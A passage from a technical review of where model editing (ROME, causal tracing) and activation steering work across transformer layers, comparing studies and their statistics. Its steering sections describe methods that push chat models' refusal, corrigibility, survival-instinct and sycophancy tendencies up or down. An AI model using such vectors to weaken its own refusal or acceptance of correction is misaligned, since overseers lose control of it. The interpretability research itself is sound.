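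Rewording the prompt can move the peak further than that. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence, and the Space Needle's at layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but if rewording can shift the result by eight layers, tracing can't distinguish layer 16 from layer 17. The peak also varies with the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found peaks at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and at layers 13 to 15 for particular instances.

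### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their tracing results with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the activation inside the MLP) into a value Wk (the MLP's output). To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first averages the keys at the last subject token over several random contexts, which gives k\*. It then uses gradient descent to find an output v\* that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what else the model says about the subject. Finally it updates the matrix:

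W′ = W + Λuᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (uᵀk\*).

C is computed from keys in Wikipedia text and keeps interference with other memories low. Multiplying out gives W′k\* = v\*, so the edited MLP outputs the new value for the old key.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used ROME to edit GPT-2-XL at layer 18, near the centre of the traced MLP effect. The default for GPT-J became layer 6. In tests at other layers and tokens of GPT-2-XL, edits carried over to paraphrases best at the last subject token and around layer 18, which agreed with the tracing. But the paper did not claim that layer 18 was unique, and conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

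### Nine layers and 652 facts

The agreement in GPT-2-XL was between two averages. Hase and colleagues asked whether it also held for individual facts, so that if tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, each edit works best at its own layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one, editing at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, plus the default layer 6. For each fact and layer, they also measured the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered, using a window of five layers.

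Their rewrite score measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the possible increase:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before).

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except 28. Edits worked in places where tracing had found little of the fact. Across facts, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most layers.

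They then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. They concluded that the choice of layer matters a great deal and that tracing does not help in choosing one.

### Where the 94.7% comes from

The layer can explain nearly all the variance even when nearly every layer works. R² is the share of the variation that a predictor explains, and one layer that fails completely can produce almost all of that variation.

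The published regression errors are enough to check this. The layer-only regression has a root-mean-square error of 0.073, so the variance left within layers is 0.073² ≈ 0.0053. That is the unexplained 5.3% of the total, so

total variance ≈ 0.0053 / 0.053 ≈ 0.100,
variance between layers ≈ 0.947 × 0.100 ≈ 0.095.

The regression on tracing alone gives nearly the same total, 0.315² / 0.984 ≈ 0.101. If eight of the nine layers share one average and layer 28 differs from it by a gap g, the variance between layers is (1/9)(8/9)g² ≈ 0.099g². Setting this equal to 0.095 gives g ≈ 0.98. Since the other layers average about 0.97, the average at layer 28 must be close to zero. If the regression used only eight layers, leaving out layer 6, the gap is 0.93 and the conclusion is the same.

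The average rewrite scores of the eight layers where editing works all lie between 0.96 and 1, so the variance among them is at most 0.02² = 0.0004. Layer 28 therefore accounts for more than 99% of the variance between layers. Without layer 28, the choice of layer would explain at most about 7% of the variance in rewrite score, assuming that scores vary about equally within every layer.

The transformer's structure explains why layer 28 fails. ROME changes the MLP's output at the last token of the subject, but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt. Only attention in a later layer can carry the change there, and layer 28 is the last layer, so almost nothing written at the subject token can reach the prediction. The failure is therefore weak evidence about where GPT-J stores facts. The 94.7% mostly reflects the difference between one layer that cannot work and eight that do,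 and gives no reason to prefer layer 6 to layer 5.

### Paraphrases separate layers better

A high rewrite score may only mean that the model gives the new answer to one exact prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore also scored the model on paraphrases of the prompt and on neighbouring subjects whose answers should not change (after an edit to Paris, Marseille should still be in France). The table gives the R² values from those regressions for ROME, with two more rows for an editing problem called Fact Forcing. The last column is the extra variance explained by tracing, as a fraction of the variance that layer alone does not explain.

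| Editing problem and score | Layer alone | Layer and tracing | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, rewrite | 0.947 | 0.948 | 2% |
| New fact, paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.303 | 3% |
| New fact, neighbours | 0.011 | 0.015 | under 1% |
| Fact Forcing, rewrite, fine-tuning one layer | 0.697 | 0.724 | 9% |
| Fact Forcing, rewrite, fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 | 9% |

The neighbour score barely depends on which layer is edited. The paraphrase score depends on it somewhat more, although part of its 27.9% must again come from layer 28, since an edit that fails on the original prompt is unlikely to succeed on a paraphrase. An extra measure, which checks whether the edit damages the model's general description of the subject, mostly showed the opposite trend, favouring later layers. When Hase and colleagues averaged it with the other three scores, the profile across layers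 flattened and shifted slightly towards the middle of the network.

A later comparison shows more clearly how rewrite scores hide differences. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited three models with a corrected version of ROME. They compared a layer chosen by a gradient method with the average of three randomly drawn layers:

| Model | Rewrite, random layers | Rewrite, chosen layer | Paraphrase, random layers | Paraphrase, chosen layer |
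|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

In Llama 2, the chosen layer and three random layers have almost identical rewrite scores, but the chosen layer scores nine points higher on paraphrases. Three random layers make a rough baseline, and one of them may be as bad as GPT-J's layer 28. Still, the choice of layer can matter for generalisation even when the edit succeeds at nearly any layer. These results don't show that one layer is better than its immediate neighbours.

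### Where a fact is held and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing what tracing measures from what editing measures. Tracing identifies which activations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows where a change to the network will alter the model's output. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The two methods can point to different layers because all layers add to a shared residual stream, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can override those of five or ten others, whether they come before or after it.

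They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge a difficulty with it. If layers depend on receiving particular inputs from earlier ones, it should matter where new information enters. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT for the finding that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that swapping them arbitrarily does great damage.

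Tracing and editing may have disagreed only because they are such different operations. Tracing restores a true fact under noise, while the standard edit inserts a false one without noise. To test this, Hase and colleagues tried four variants of editing that were closer to tracing. One made the model give the answer it had given under noise, another erased the true fact, and a third strengthened it. The fourth, Fact Forcing, was the closest to tracing because the edit had to make the model produce the true answer from the same noisy input.

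Only Fact Forcing with constrained fine-tuning, which trains the weights directly but limits how far each one may move, showed a clear positive relation between tracing effects and edit success. With this method, adding tracing effects to the choice of layer raised the R² for predicting rewrite score by 0.027 for edits to one layer and by 0.032 for edits to five, the largest gains under any condition. Hase and colleagues call these gains small, and they are small as a share of all the variance. But the variance explained by the choice of layer includes the effect of any layers where editing failed outright. Tracing explained about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained, compared with about 2% for the standard edit. Tracing therefore helps somewhat to predict which edits will succeed when the edit resembles the trace, but it is still a poor guide to choosing a layer.

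The main result also held for GPT-2-XL at 14 layers, a second set of facts, a ten-layer tracing window, and a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have helped most (R² rose only from 0.927 to 0.929). A remaining weakness is that the methods were tuned to score close to 99% at layer 6, which left little variation between facts at the working layers for tracing to predict.

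### Later tests

If each fact had its own best layer, editing all of them at one fixed layer should work less well. Datta and colleagues measured the difference by editing every fact at each layer in turn. On one standard dataset, the best fixed layer in GPT-2-XL scored 0.987, against 1.000 when each fact was edited at its own best layer. On another, the gap was larger, at 0.826 against 0.890. They found no significant difference in five of fifteen combinations of model and dataset. The comparison favours the per-fact layers, because each fact gets whichever layer happened to score highest, so the real difference is probably smaller. They call such fixed layers "golden", but they also report that several layers may be about equally good. The good layers were at different depths in the three models, but largely the same across datasets within each model.

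In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated the comparison on models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Edits succeeded broadly across layers and worked best in the early-to-middle range. That range overlapped with the range found by causal tracing but did not match it exactly, so they chose layers by measuring edit success directly. Their method edits several adjacent layers together, so the result concerns bands of layers.

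Researchers still use tracing to choose which band of layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects the run of layers with the largest total tracing effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing on Gemma 2 2B to justify editing layers 3 to 10, but it also tests eight candidate bands on the same 1,000 facts, and that test, unlike tracing, is evidence about where to edit.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the last three layers of Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text, with editing layers chosen by tracing and layers chosen separately for each input. Success on the edited item was 94.8%, 95.2% and 96.0% respectively, and scores on a stricter test of generalisation were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3%. Here tracing did better than a baseline at the very end of the network, and the gap was again mainly in generalisation.

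### From weight edits to steering

ROME edits weights, but its effect on the residual stream is close to steering. For any key k, the edited MLP outputs

W′k = Wk + (uᵀk)Λ.

The rank-one edit adds a fixed vector, Λ, with a strength, uᵀk, that depends on the token. The strength is high at the edited subject and should be close to zero on unrelated text. A steering vector with a constant coefficient is also a fixed vector added to the activations, but its strength is the same at every token. Conversely, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that for any change to an MLP's activations along a single direction, there is a rank-one weight edit that changes that layer's output identically at the same token.

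Steering should therefore show the same gap between where information is held and where an intervention works. Wang and Veitch (2025) found this gap in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where they edited activations to make Alpaca-7B, a model built on Llama, more truthful. They used linear probes to find the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads from which truthfulness could be read most accurately. Edits with difference-in-means vectors worked far better at those heads than at random sets of 16, where they often had no noticeable effect. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the vectors to favour truthful answers, random sets often did as well as the probed heads, and both came close to fine-tuning across the model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched fine-tuning, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

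The experiment varied heads, not whole layers, and 19 of the 24 single heads did not reach that level, so locations are not all interchangeable. But it shows that a location can seem special because of how the researcher made the vector. ROME also optimises v\* afresh at every layer, so its broad profile in GPT-J is evidence about vectors trained separately for each layer. A sweep with difference-in-means vectors could have a sharper peak in the same model.

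The GPT-J results do not answer the other two questions about neighbouring layers. None of these experiments moved a value optimised at layer 5 to layer 6, and even equal rewrite scores would not show that edits at the two layers work through the same heads and MLPs. Layers 5 and 6 are also the only adjacent pair that Hase and colleagues edited in GPT-J. Their average scores were both above 96%, so they differ by less than four points.

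The failure at layer 28 should not carry over to steering in the same form. A steering vector added at every token, or at the last one, doesn't need later attention to carry it to the position where the model predicts the next word. Steering this late may still work badly, but for a different reason. Steering also usually targets a tendency across many prompts and whole passages, such as flattery or refusal. That makes it more like the paraphrase test than the rewrite test, and layers that do equally well on a single prompt may differ once the behaviour has to generalise.

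## Behaviour vectors in Llama 2 and later chat models

Much of the research on steering tendencies such as flattery or refusal follows a method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; cited in many later papers as Rimsky et al.) tested on Meta's Llama 2 chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, uses multiple-choice questions, such as one that asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. The researchers run the model on each question twice, once with each letter appended, and record the residual stream at the letter. They then take the difference in means over hundreds of questions at every layer. The two texts in each pair differ in only one token, so most of what the question contributes cancels.

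They did this for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) and coordination with other AI systems.

### The peak in Llama 2

To compare layers, Panickssery and colleagues injected each vector at the layer it came from, at every token after the user's prompt, with multipliers of −1 and +1. On 50 new questions per behaviour, they measured the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. In the 7B model (32 layers), the effect was largest at "layer 13 and adjacent layers", so the peak was at least three layers wide. In the 13B model (40 layers), the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

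Some experiments on the 13B model steered at layer 13, just below its usual best layer. Changing the steering multiplier from −1 to +1 raised the average probability from 0.45 to 0.83 for corrigibility, from 0.42 to 0.78 for hallucination and from 0.28 to 0.63 for survival instinct. Sycophancy hardly moved, from 0.56 to 0.60. So a layer next to the usual best one can steer most of these behaviours well, although these figures don't show how much better layer 14 or 15 would have done.

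The position of the peak is less certain than the band around it. Panickssery and colleagues selected the best layer on the same 50 questions they used to report the effects, which favours whichever layer happened to do well on those questions. They also used the same two multipliers at every layer without rescaling the vectors, whose length varies with depth. They acknowledge that this could skew the ranking of layers.

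### One vector moved to other layers

Panickssery and colleagues then injected the layer-13 vector at other layers. It still worked, and its effect was even larger at some earlier layers, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They concluded that the vector is a general representation of the behaviour and not specific to layer 13. They explained the drop by saying that, by that point, the model has already used the information that the vector changes.

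In the ordinary sweep, vectors made at layer 13 and its neighbours worked best. If the two experiments are on the same scale, then at the early layers where the transferred vector did better than at layer 13, it must also have beaten the vectors made at those layers. That would mean injection works at those layers, but their activations do not yet yield a good vector. This fits a separate observation by Panickssery and colleagues, who projected the refusal examples onto two dimensions and found that the two kinds of answer separated suddenly at layer 10. The rise towards layer 13 may therefore reflect better extraction, while the fall after it reflects worse injection.

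Some of the gain at earlier layers may come from the vector being stronger relative to the residual stream. If the stream in Llama 2 grows by 4.5% per layer, as it does in GPT-2-XL, a vector of fixed length is about 25% stronger relative to the stream at layer 8 than at layer 13. At layer 17 it is about 16% weaker than at layer 13, which seems too small a change to explain a steep drop.

### Reading a grid of extraction and injection layers

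Researchers could extend the layer-13 test by making a vector at every layer and injecting each one at every layer. The results would form a grid, with a row for each vector and a column for each injection layer. The layer-13 test fills one row, and the ordinary sweep, which injects each vector at the layer it came from, fills the diagonal. Each column would compare vectors from different layers at the same injection layer.

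An invented example shows why the diagonal alone can mislead. Suppose that the quality of the vector rises with depth, from 0.4 at layer 9 to 0.9 at layer 13 and 1.0 at layer 17. Suppose also that the model's response to an injected vector falls with depth, from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.3, and that the steering effect is the product of the two:

| Extraction layer | Injected at 9 | Injected at 13 | Injected at 17 |
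|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | **0.40** | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 0.90 | **0.81** | 0.27 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 0.90 | **0.30** |

The diagonal, in bold, peaks at layer 13. That layer is the best choice only if the vector must be made and injected at the same layer, since each step on its own works better at another layer. The middle row also has the pattern that Panickssery and colleagues found, with a larger effect at earlier layers and a steep drop by layer 17.

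Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied the extraction and injection layers separately in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested four roughly evenly spaced depths for each, at a range of strengths, and reported the best score across all combinations. This suits their aim of comparing texts as sources for vectors, but the best score alone does not show whether the vector worked best at the layer it was extracted from. The depths are also about eight layers apart in a 32-layer model, too far to compare neighbours. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tests refusal vectors at every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models, but only injects each vector at the layer it was extracted from.

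Real grids can also contain scores below chance, which the invented one leaves out. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), a study of Greek word order, trained probes at each layer and tested them at the others. Probes transferred well across a broad range of middle layers, but probes from late layers scored below chance on early ones. They tended to choose the wrong class, so the direction had in effect changed sign. If a steering vector's direction reversed in the same way, moving the vector from a late layer to an early one would push the model the wrong way. Such a reversal is much less likely between adjacent layers in the middle of the network.

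### Four chat models and seven behaviours

The sweep that led Tan and colleagues to fix layer 13 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B was a repeat of the CAA sweep on 40 datasets. Raj selected a layer for each behaviour separately, using the seven behaviours from the original study and four models. The first three models in this table have 32 layers and Qwen2.5 has 28, with numbering from zero:

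| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Myopic reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| AI coordination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

For hallucination, Raj used 900 questions to make the vectors, 300 to select the layer and 300 for the final test. The corrigibility dataset was the smallest, with 204, 68 and 68 questions for the same three steps. The score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two options.

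At each layer, Raj rescaled the seven vectors to their average length, so that a given coefficient adds a vector of the same length for every behaviour. The two-stage search took the best of several coefficients at each candidate layer, which is fairer than the original sweep. But the coefficients stopped at 2, so the maximum relative strength was higher at layers where the vectors were long compared with the residual stream.

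After choosing the layer, Raj chose the coefficient that steered most while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. On new questions, 40 of the 55 settings chosen with a limit of 3 points still steered the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did. Raj did not use the benchmarks to choose the layer, so the method could not select a neighbouring layer that had a slightly smaller effect but did less damage.

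For each of the 109 frozen settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 random vectors of equal length and 20 label-shuffled vectors. As a further control, Raj rescaled random vectors until they disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length random vectors in 105 settings and of the label-shuffled vectors in 79. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because each group had only 20 vectors. All the controls used the selected layer, so they confirm that the direction matters there but don't show that a neighbouring layer would do worse.

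Raj's scan of all the layers shows large effects concentrated in one band per model. The results are plotted as a heatmap, which shows where the band lies but not precisely how far layer 12 falls below layer 13. The selected layers may not be the strongest in that scan, because testing more coefficients in the second stage could change the order.

Layer 13 won 15 of the 21 selections in the three 32-layer models. If layers 11 to 15 were equally good and independent noise decided each winner, the expected number would be about four, and the chance of any one layer winning at least six of Mistral's seven selections would be about 0.2%. This agreement between behaviours suggests that the profiles share a real peak. But a gap of half a percentage point could be enough to make the same layer win repeatedly. Raj scored neighbouring layers on the same questions, probably with very similar vectors,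 so much of the noise should cancel when the layers are compared.

Another of Raj's experiments is better evidence of a narrow region. Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in another, at seven depths and with the relative strength fixed at 0.20. The average change, ignoring its sign, was 0.036 at a depth of 0.42, which is layer 13 in the 32-layer models, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Because the relative strength was fixed, it cannot explain that peak. The closest depths on either side correspond to layer 10 and to layer 15 or 16, so the region may be only a few layers wide, but the experiment does not distinguish layer 13 from layers 12 and 14. It also measures side effects on other behaviours, which may not peak at the same layer as the intended effect.

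### Function vectors and task vectors

The agreement among the 32-layer models might suggest that a layer that works for steering one model will work in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of assumption on up to 36 models from 14 families, using two methods that make a model perform a task without examples. The 11 tasks included giving a word's antonym and naming a country's capital.

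To build a function vector, researchers run the model on prompts with worked examples, average each selected attention head's output across them, and sum the averages. They then add this vector to the residual stream for a prompt without examples. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the stream at the same layer in the new prompt. A function vector is the same at every injection layer, so its layer profile measures only the effect of the injection layer, like one row of the grid. A task-vector profile follows the grid's diagonal because the extraction and injection layers change together.

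Da Silva and colleagues tried injecting vectors at every layer. For function vectors, they also tried strengths from 0.5 to 64 and from 2 to 1,024 heads. Even with the best settings, function vectors reached 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt in only 52% of model-task combinations, and task vectors did so in 35%. Some models did not respond at any layer, and among those that did, the best layer varied widely with model and task.

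They also found that task vectors had a high peak but a low average across layers, and they took this as a sign that the choice of layer matters a lot. It does matter, but we can't tell from the peak and average alone whether the peak is one layer wide. In a 32-layer model, if ten neighbouring layers gave full recovery and the rest gave none, the peak would be 1 and the average only 0.31. If only one layer worked, the peak would still be 1 and the average would be 0.03. Their function-vector tests used 50 word pairs per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to reliably detect small differences between neighbouring layers.

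These results don't contradict the clustering that Raj found, because function and task vectors are different from behaviour vectors, and replacing the whole stream is a more drastic change than adding to it. But they show that it is risky to assume a layer number will carry over to a new model or a different kind of steering.

### How much depends on the multiple-choice format

Tan and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues, and Raj all selected their layers using two-option questions. To answer one, a model has to select an option and then produce the matching letter or word. Da Silva and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiegreffe and others, which found that each model starts to promote the answer tokens at particular layers in multiple-choice tests. A behaviour vector injected after the model has selected an option may come too late to change it. That would help explain the drop around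 layer 17 in Llama 2, and it would mean that the band of effective layers depends partly on the test format.

The letters also affect the scores directly. Tan and colleagues found that a model can be easier to steer towards A than B, or towards "Yes" than "No", even though they had balanced the options when making the vectors. The preferred option changes with the dataset, and in some datasets this bias explained much of the variation between questions. A layer's score in such a sweep therefore combines its effect on the behaviour with its effect on the choice of letter.

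CAA also records activations at the answer letter. Ye and colleagues compared token positions for recording activations, using free-text tests such as making the model use many emoji or mention coffee. Vectors from the last token of the prompt, before any answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 24.8% for vectors from the last token of a prompt and its answer. The gap was smaller with plain difference-in-means vectors in Gemma 2 9B, at 76.7% against 63.7%. Their answers were whole responses instead of single letters, so this is only a rough comparison with CAA. Still, if the token position changes the quality of the vector this much, it could also change which layer gives the best one.

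For other tasks, steering works at different layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a vector injected at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while one injected at the middle layer, 13, did nothing. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the language of the output. This worked at layers 17 to 23 in Qwen 3.5 2B, while Llama 3.2 1B was sensitive to steering across its early to middle layers. In the Qwen model, layer 12 resisted steering from English to Chinese but not from Chinese to English. The paper attributes this to a change in how the model processes language at that depth, which remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a layer can be special for steering in only one direction.

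The format can't be the whole explanation, because Raj gave all four models the same questions and the band lay at 35% to 52% of the depth in the Llama and Mistral models but at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. The best explanation for the clustering is a region whose position depends on the model and probably also on the task. Within that region, steering is often strongest at layer 13 in 32-layer chat models answering two-option questions, but none of these studies measures its advantage over layers 12 and 14 precisely enough to call it special.

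It is also unclear whether steering at layer 13 would have the largest effect in ordinary conversation. Panickssery and colleagues found that their vectors also changed free-text answers, but Raj's results were mixed. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy in free text rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. One possible reason is that Raj selected the layer using multiple-choice questions, and it may be a poor choice for free text. Another is that the vector may capture the choice between two answers better than the behaviour itself.

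## Vectors trained separately at each layer for mathematical reasoning

A difference-in-means vector can fail even at a good injection layer because of problems with how it was extracted. Training a separate vector at each layer avoids most of these problems. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, by Viacheslav Sinii and colleagues, does this for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

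### One vector at one layer

Sinii and colleagues froze the model's weights and added a single vector to the residual stream as it left one layer. They then trained only that vector, by reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program rewarded the correct ones. If r is a solution's reward and b is the average reward for the same problem, the training signal is

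a = r − b.

Training changes the vector to make solutions more probable when a is positive and less probable when a is negative. Repeating this for every layer produced 28 vectors for Qwen and 32 for Llama.

Training sets each vector's length as well as its direction, so there is no coefficient to choose. This makes it a fairer test for a privileged layer than any of the earlier sweeps. But training may work better at some layers than at others, which would also affect the scores. The published error ranges come from repeated evaluations of the same vectors, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the vectors were trained again.

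### Accuracy at each layer

The score is the average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Three are small competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and three are larger (MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench). In the main experiments, the model sampled its answers, choosing each token at random according to its predicted probability.

With sampling, Qwen scored 14.3% without steering and 42.8% with a trained vector at every layer. A single vector raised the score to 34.6% at layer 0, 37.4% at layer 9 and 30.4% at layer 27, the last layer. The middle layers did best, but none matched steering at all layers. Llama scored 11.8% without steering and 26.1% with all layers steered. Single vectors at layers 0 to 14 scored between 21.1% and 24.7%, with the highest at layer 9. Those at layers 22 to 30 scored between 20% and 23%, and the one at the last layer scored only 14.7%.

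The model can also answer greedily, by always taking the most probable token. The table gives Qwen's greedy scores for every layer, in order, with a second average that leaves out the small competition sets (all in per cent):

| Layers steered | All six tests | Three larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6, one at a time | 37.4, 41.1, 41.7, 40.7, 38.7, 39.7, 39.7 | 48.3, 48.4, 49.5, 48.9, 48.7, 48.4, 48.2 |
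| 7 to 13, one at a time | 41.3, 39.7, 40.5, 41.5, 42.4, 42.8, 40.1 | 50.0, 48.7, 50.4, 49.3, 51.2, 51.1, 50.6 |
| 14 to 20, one at a time | 43.3, 43.9, 41.8, 42.7, 39.8, 38.3, 36.5 | 51.7, 51.2, 51.8, 51.8, 49.4, 50.1, 47.8 |
| 21 to 27, one at a time | 39.4, 37.1, 31.4, 33.4, 40.8, 39.6, 38.7 | 50.1, 47.2, 34.3, 38.3, 48.3, 47.0, 48.4 |
| All layers at once | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| None (base model) | 24.8 | 27.7 |
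| None (all weights fine-tuned) | 46.0 | 52.7 |

With greedy decoding, the vectors at layers 12, 14, 15 and 17 each score at least as well as all-layer steering. Sinii and colleagues infer that a single vector affects the right mechanisms but leaves too much probability on bad next tokens, so sampling sometimes picks one that greedy decoding would avoid.

On the larger tests, layers 11 to 17 all score between 50.6% and 51.8%, so they form a plateau if differences of up to 1.2 points are ignored. For comparison, a score near 78% on MATH500 has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The vector at any one of these seven layers does about as well as steering every layer. The six-test average appears to peak at layer 15 and dip at layer 13, but it gives each small test as much weight as the 500 questions of MATH500. The two AIME sets have only 30 questions each, and AMC has 40. Layer 14 beats layer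 13 by 3.2 points on this average, and 1.7 of those points come from three more correct answers on AIME 2024.

### The dip at layers 23 and 24

Two of Qwen's layers do much worse than their neighbours. Accuracy on MATH500 falls from 75.5% at layer 22 to 60.4% at layer 23 and 65.1% at layer 24, then rises to 77.0% at layer 25. With 500 questions, differences of 10 to 15 points are too large to be noise in the test.

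To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector after each step between layer 24's MLP and layer 25's. The vector added just before layer 25's first normalisation worked poorly, but the one added just after that normalisation matched the performance of layer 25's own vector. Layer 25's attention can therefore make good use of a trained vector, but the normalisation interferes with a vector added to the residual stream before it.

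The experiment shows which step causes the problem but not why. One possible explanation is that the residual stream has such a large norm at this point that only a very large vector changes the input to attention much, and a vector that large may do harm in later layers.

The dip at layer 24 is also puzzling because the residual stream carries a vector injected there into layer 25 and past it. The vector trained at layer 25 should therefore still help when injected at layer 24, unless layer 25 responds to it in a harmful way. If it did help, the dip would be partly due to a failure of training. Otherwise, layer 24 would be a worse injection site than layer 25 even for a good vector.

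### How far an injected vector persists

Single vectors at most layers give similar scores, so Sinii and colleagues tested whether a vector injected early simply turns into the vector that a later layer would have learned. They ran each input with and without the vector s(i), injected at layer i, and subtracted the residual streams at a later layer ℓ:

Δ(i, ℓ) = stream after layer ℓ with s(i) − stream after layer ℓ without it.

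This difference, or shift, is whatever the injected vector has become by layer ℓ. They measured it in two ways:

- The first cosine compares each token's shift with the average shift over the dataset. It is high if the vector has much the same effect on every input.
- The second compares each token's shift with s(ℓ), the vector trained at layer ℓ. It is high if the early vector has turned into something like the later one.

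These are the results for the vector injected at layer 10 in Qwen. The last column is the second cosine divided by the first. If the shifts have similar lengths, this ratio estimates the cosine between the average shift and the later layer's own vector.

| Measured after layer | Each shift and the average shift | Each shift and that layer's own vector | Average shift and that layer's own vector |
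|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 19 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 27 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

One layer after injection, the first cosine is at least 0.8 at every layer in Qwen and at least 0.74 in Llama. This matters for the earlier (I + J)v argument because a single fixed vector at the next layer can replace the original only if the shift is similar for all prompts. At a cosine of 0.85, the shift is mostly the same across prompts, but its component perpendicular to the average is about half as long as the whole shift. After ten layers, a single vector would be a much worse substitute.

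The second cosine falls faster. Sinii and colleagues describe the shifts as nearly orthogonal to later layers' own vectors, but this holds only for distant layers. Between adjacent layers in Qwen, the cosine ranges from 0.17 to 0.68, and from layer 2 to layer 17 it stays at or above 0.43. Unrelated directions would have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. In Llama the values for adjacent layers are lower, around 0.2 in the early layers and 0.25 to 0.3 in the middle, but still far above chance.

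In Qwen, the highest cosine is 0.68, between the shift from layer 23 and the vector trained at layer 24. The lowest is 0.17, between the shift from layer 24 and the vector trained at layer 25. Training therefore produced similar vectors at layers 23 and 24, where steering works poorly, and a different kind of vector works from layer 25 onwards. This fits the finding that the obstacle is at the input to layer 25.

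### Similar shifts at the output

Vectors injected at different layers produce similar shifts by the end of the network. Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift at the output for each injection layer and compared the averages. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the averages for any two layers before the last is at least 0.75, with a mean of 0.9. These layers form two groups, 0 to 17 and 18 to 26, with higher similarity within each group. The average for the last layer has a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others.

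The division at layer 18 also appears in the trained vectors. The cosine between a shift and the next layer's own vector drops from 0.55 at layer 15 to 0.33 at layer 17, and the greedy score starts to fall at layer 18. These observations come from one model and don't explain what changes at layer 18.

Sinii and colleagues interpret the shared shift by comparing it with the directions that raise each token's probability. The shift points strongly away from tokens in Korean, Chinese, Thai and Arabic, with cosines as low as −0.6, so steering before the last layer makes these tokens less likely. They suggest that such tokens do harm when the model is solving a problem posed in English. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from suppressing them. Blocking those tokens in the unsteered model would test this more directly.

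### The last layer and the one before it

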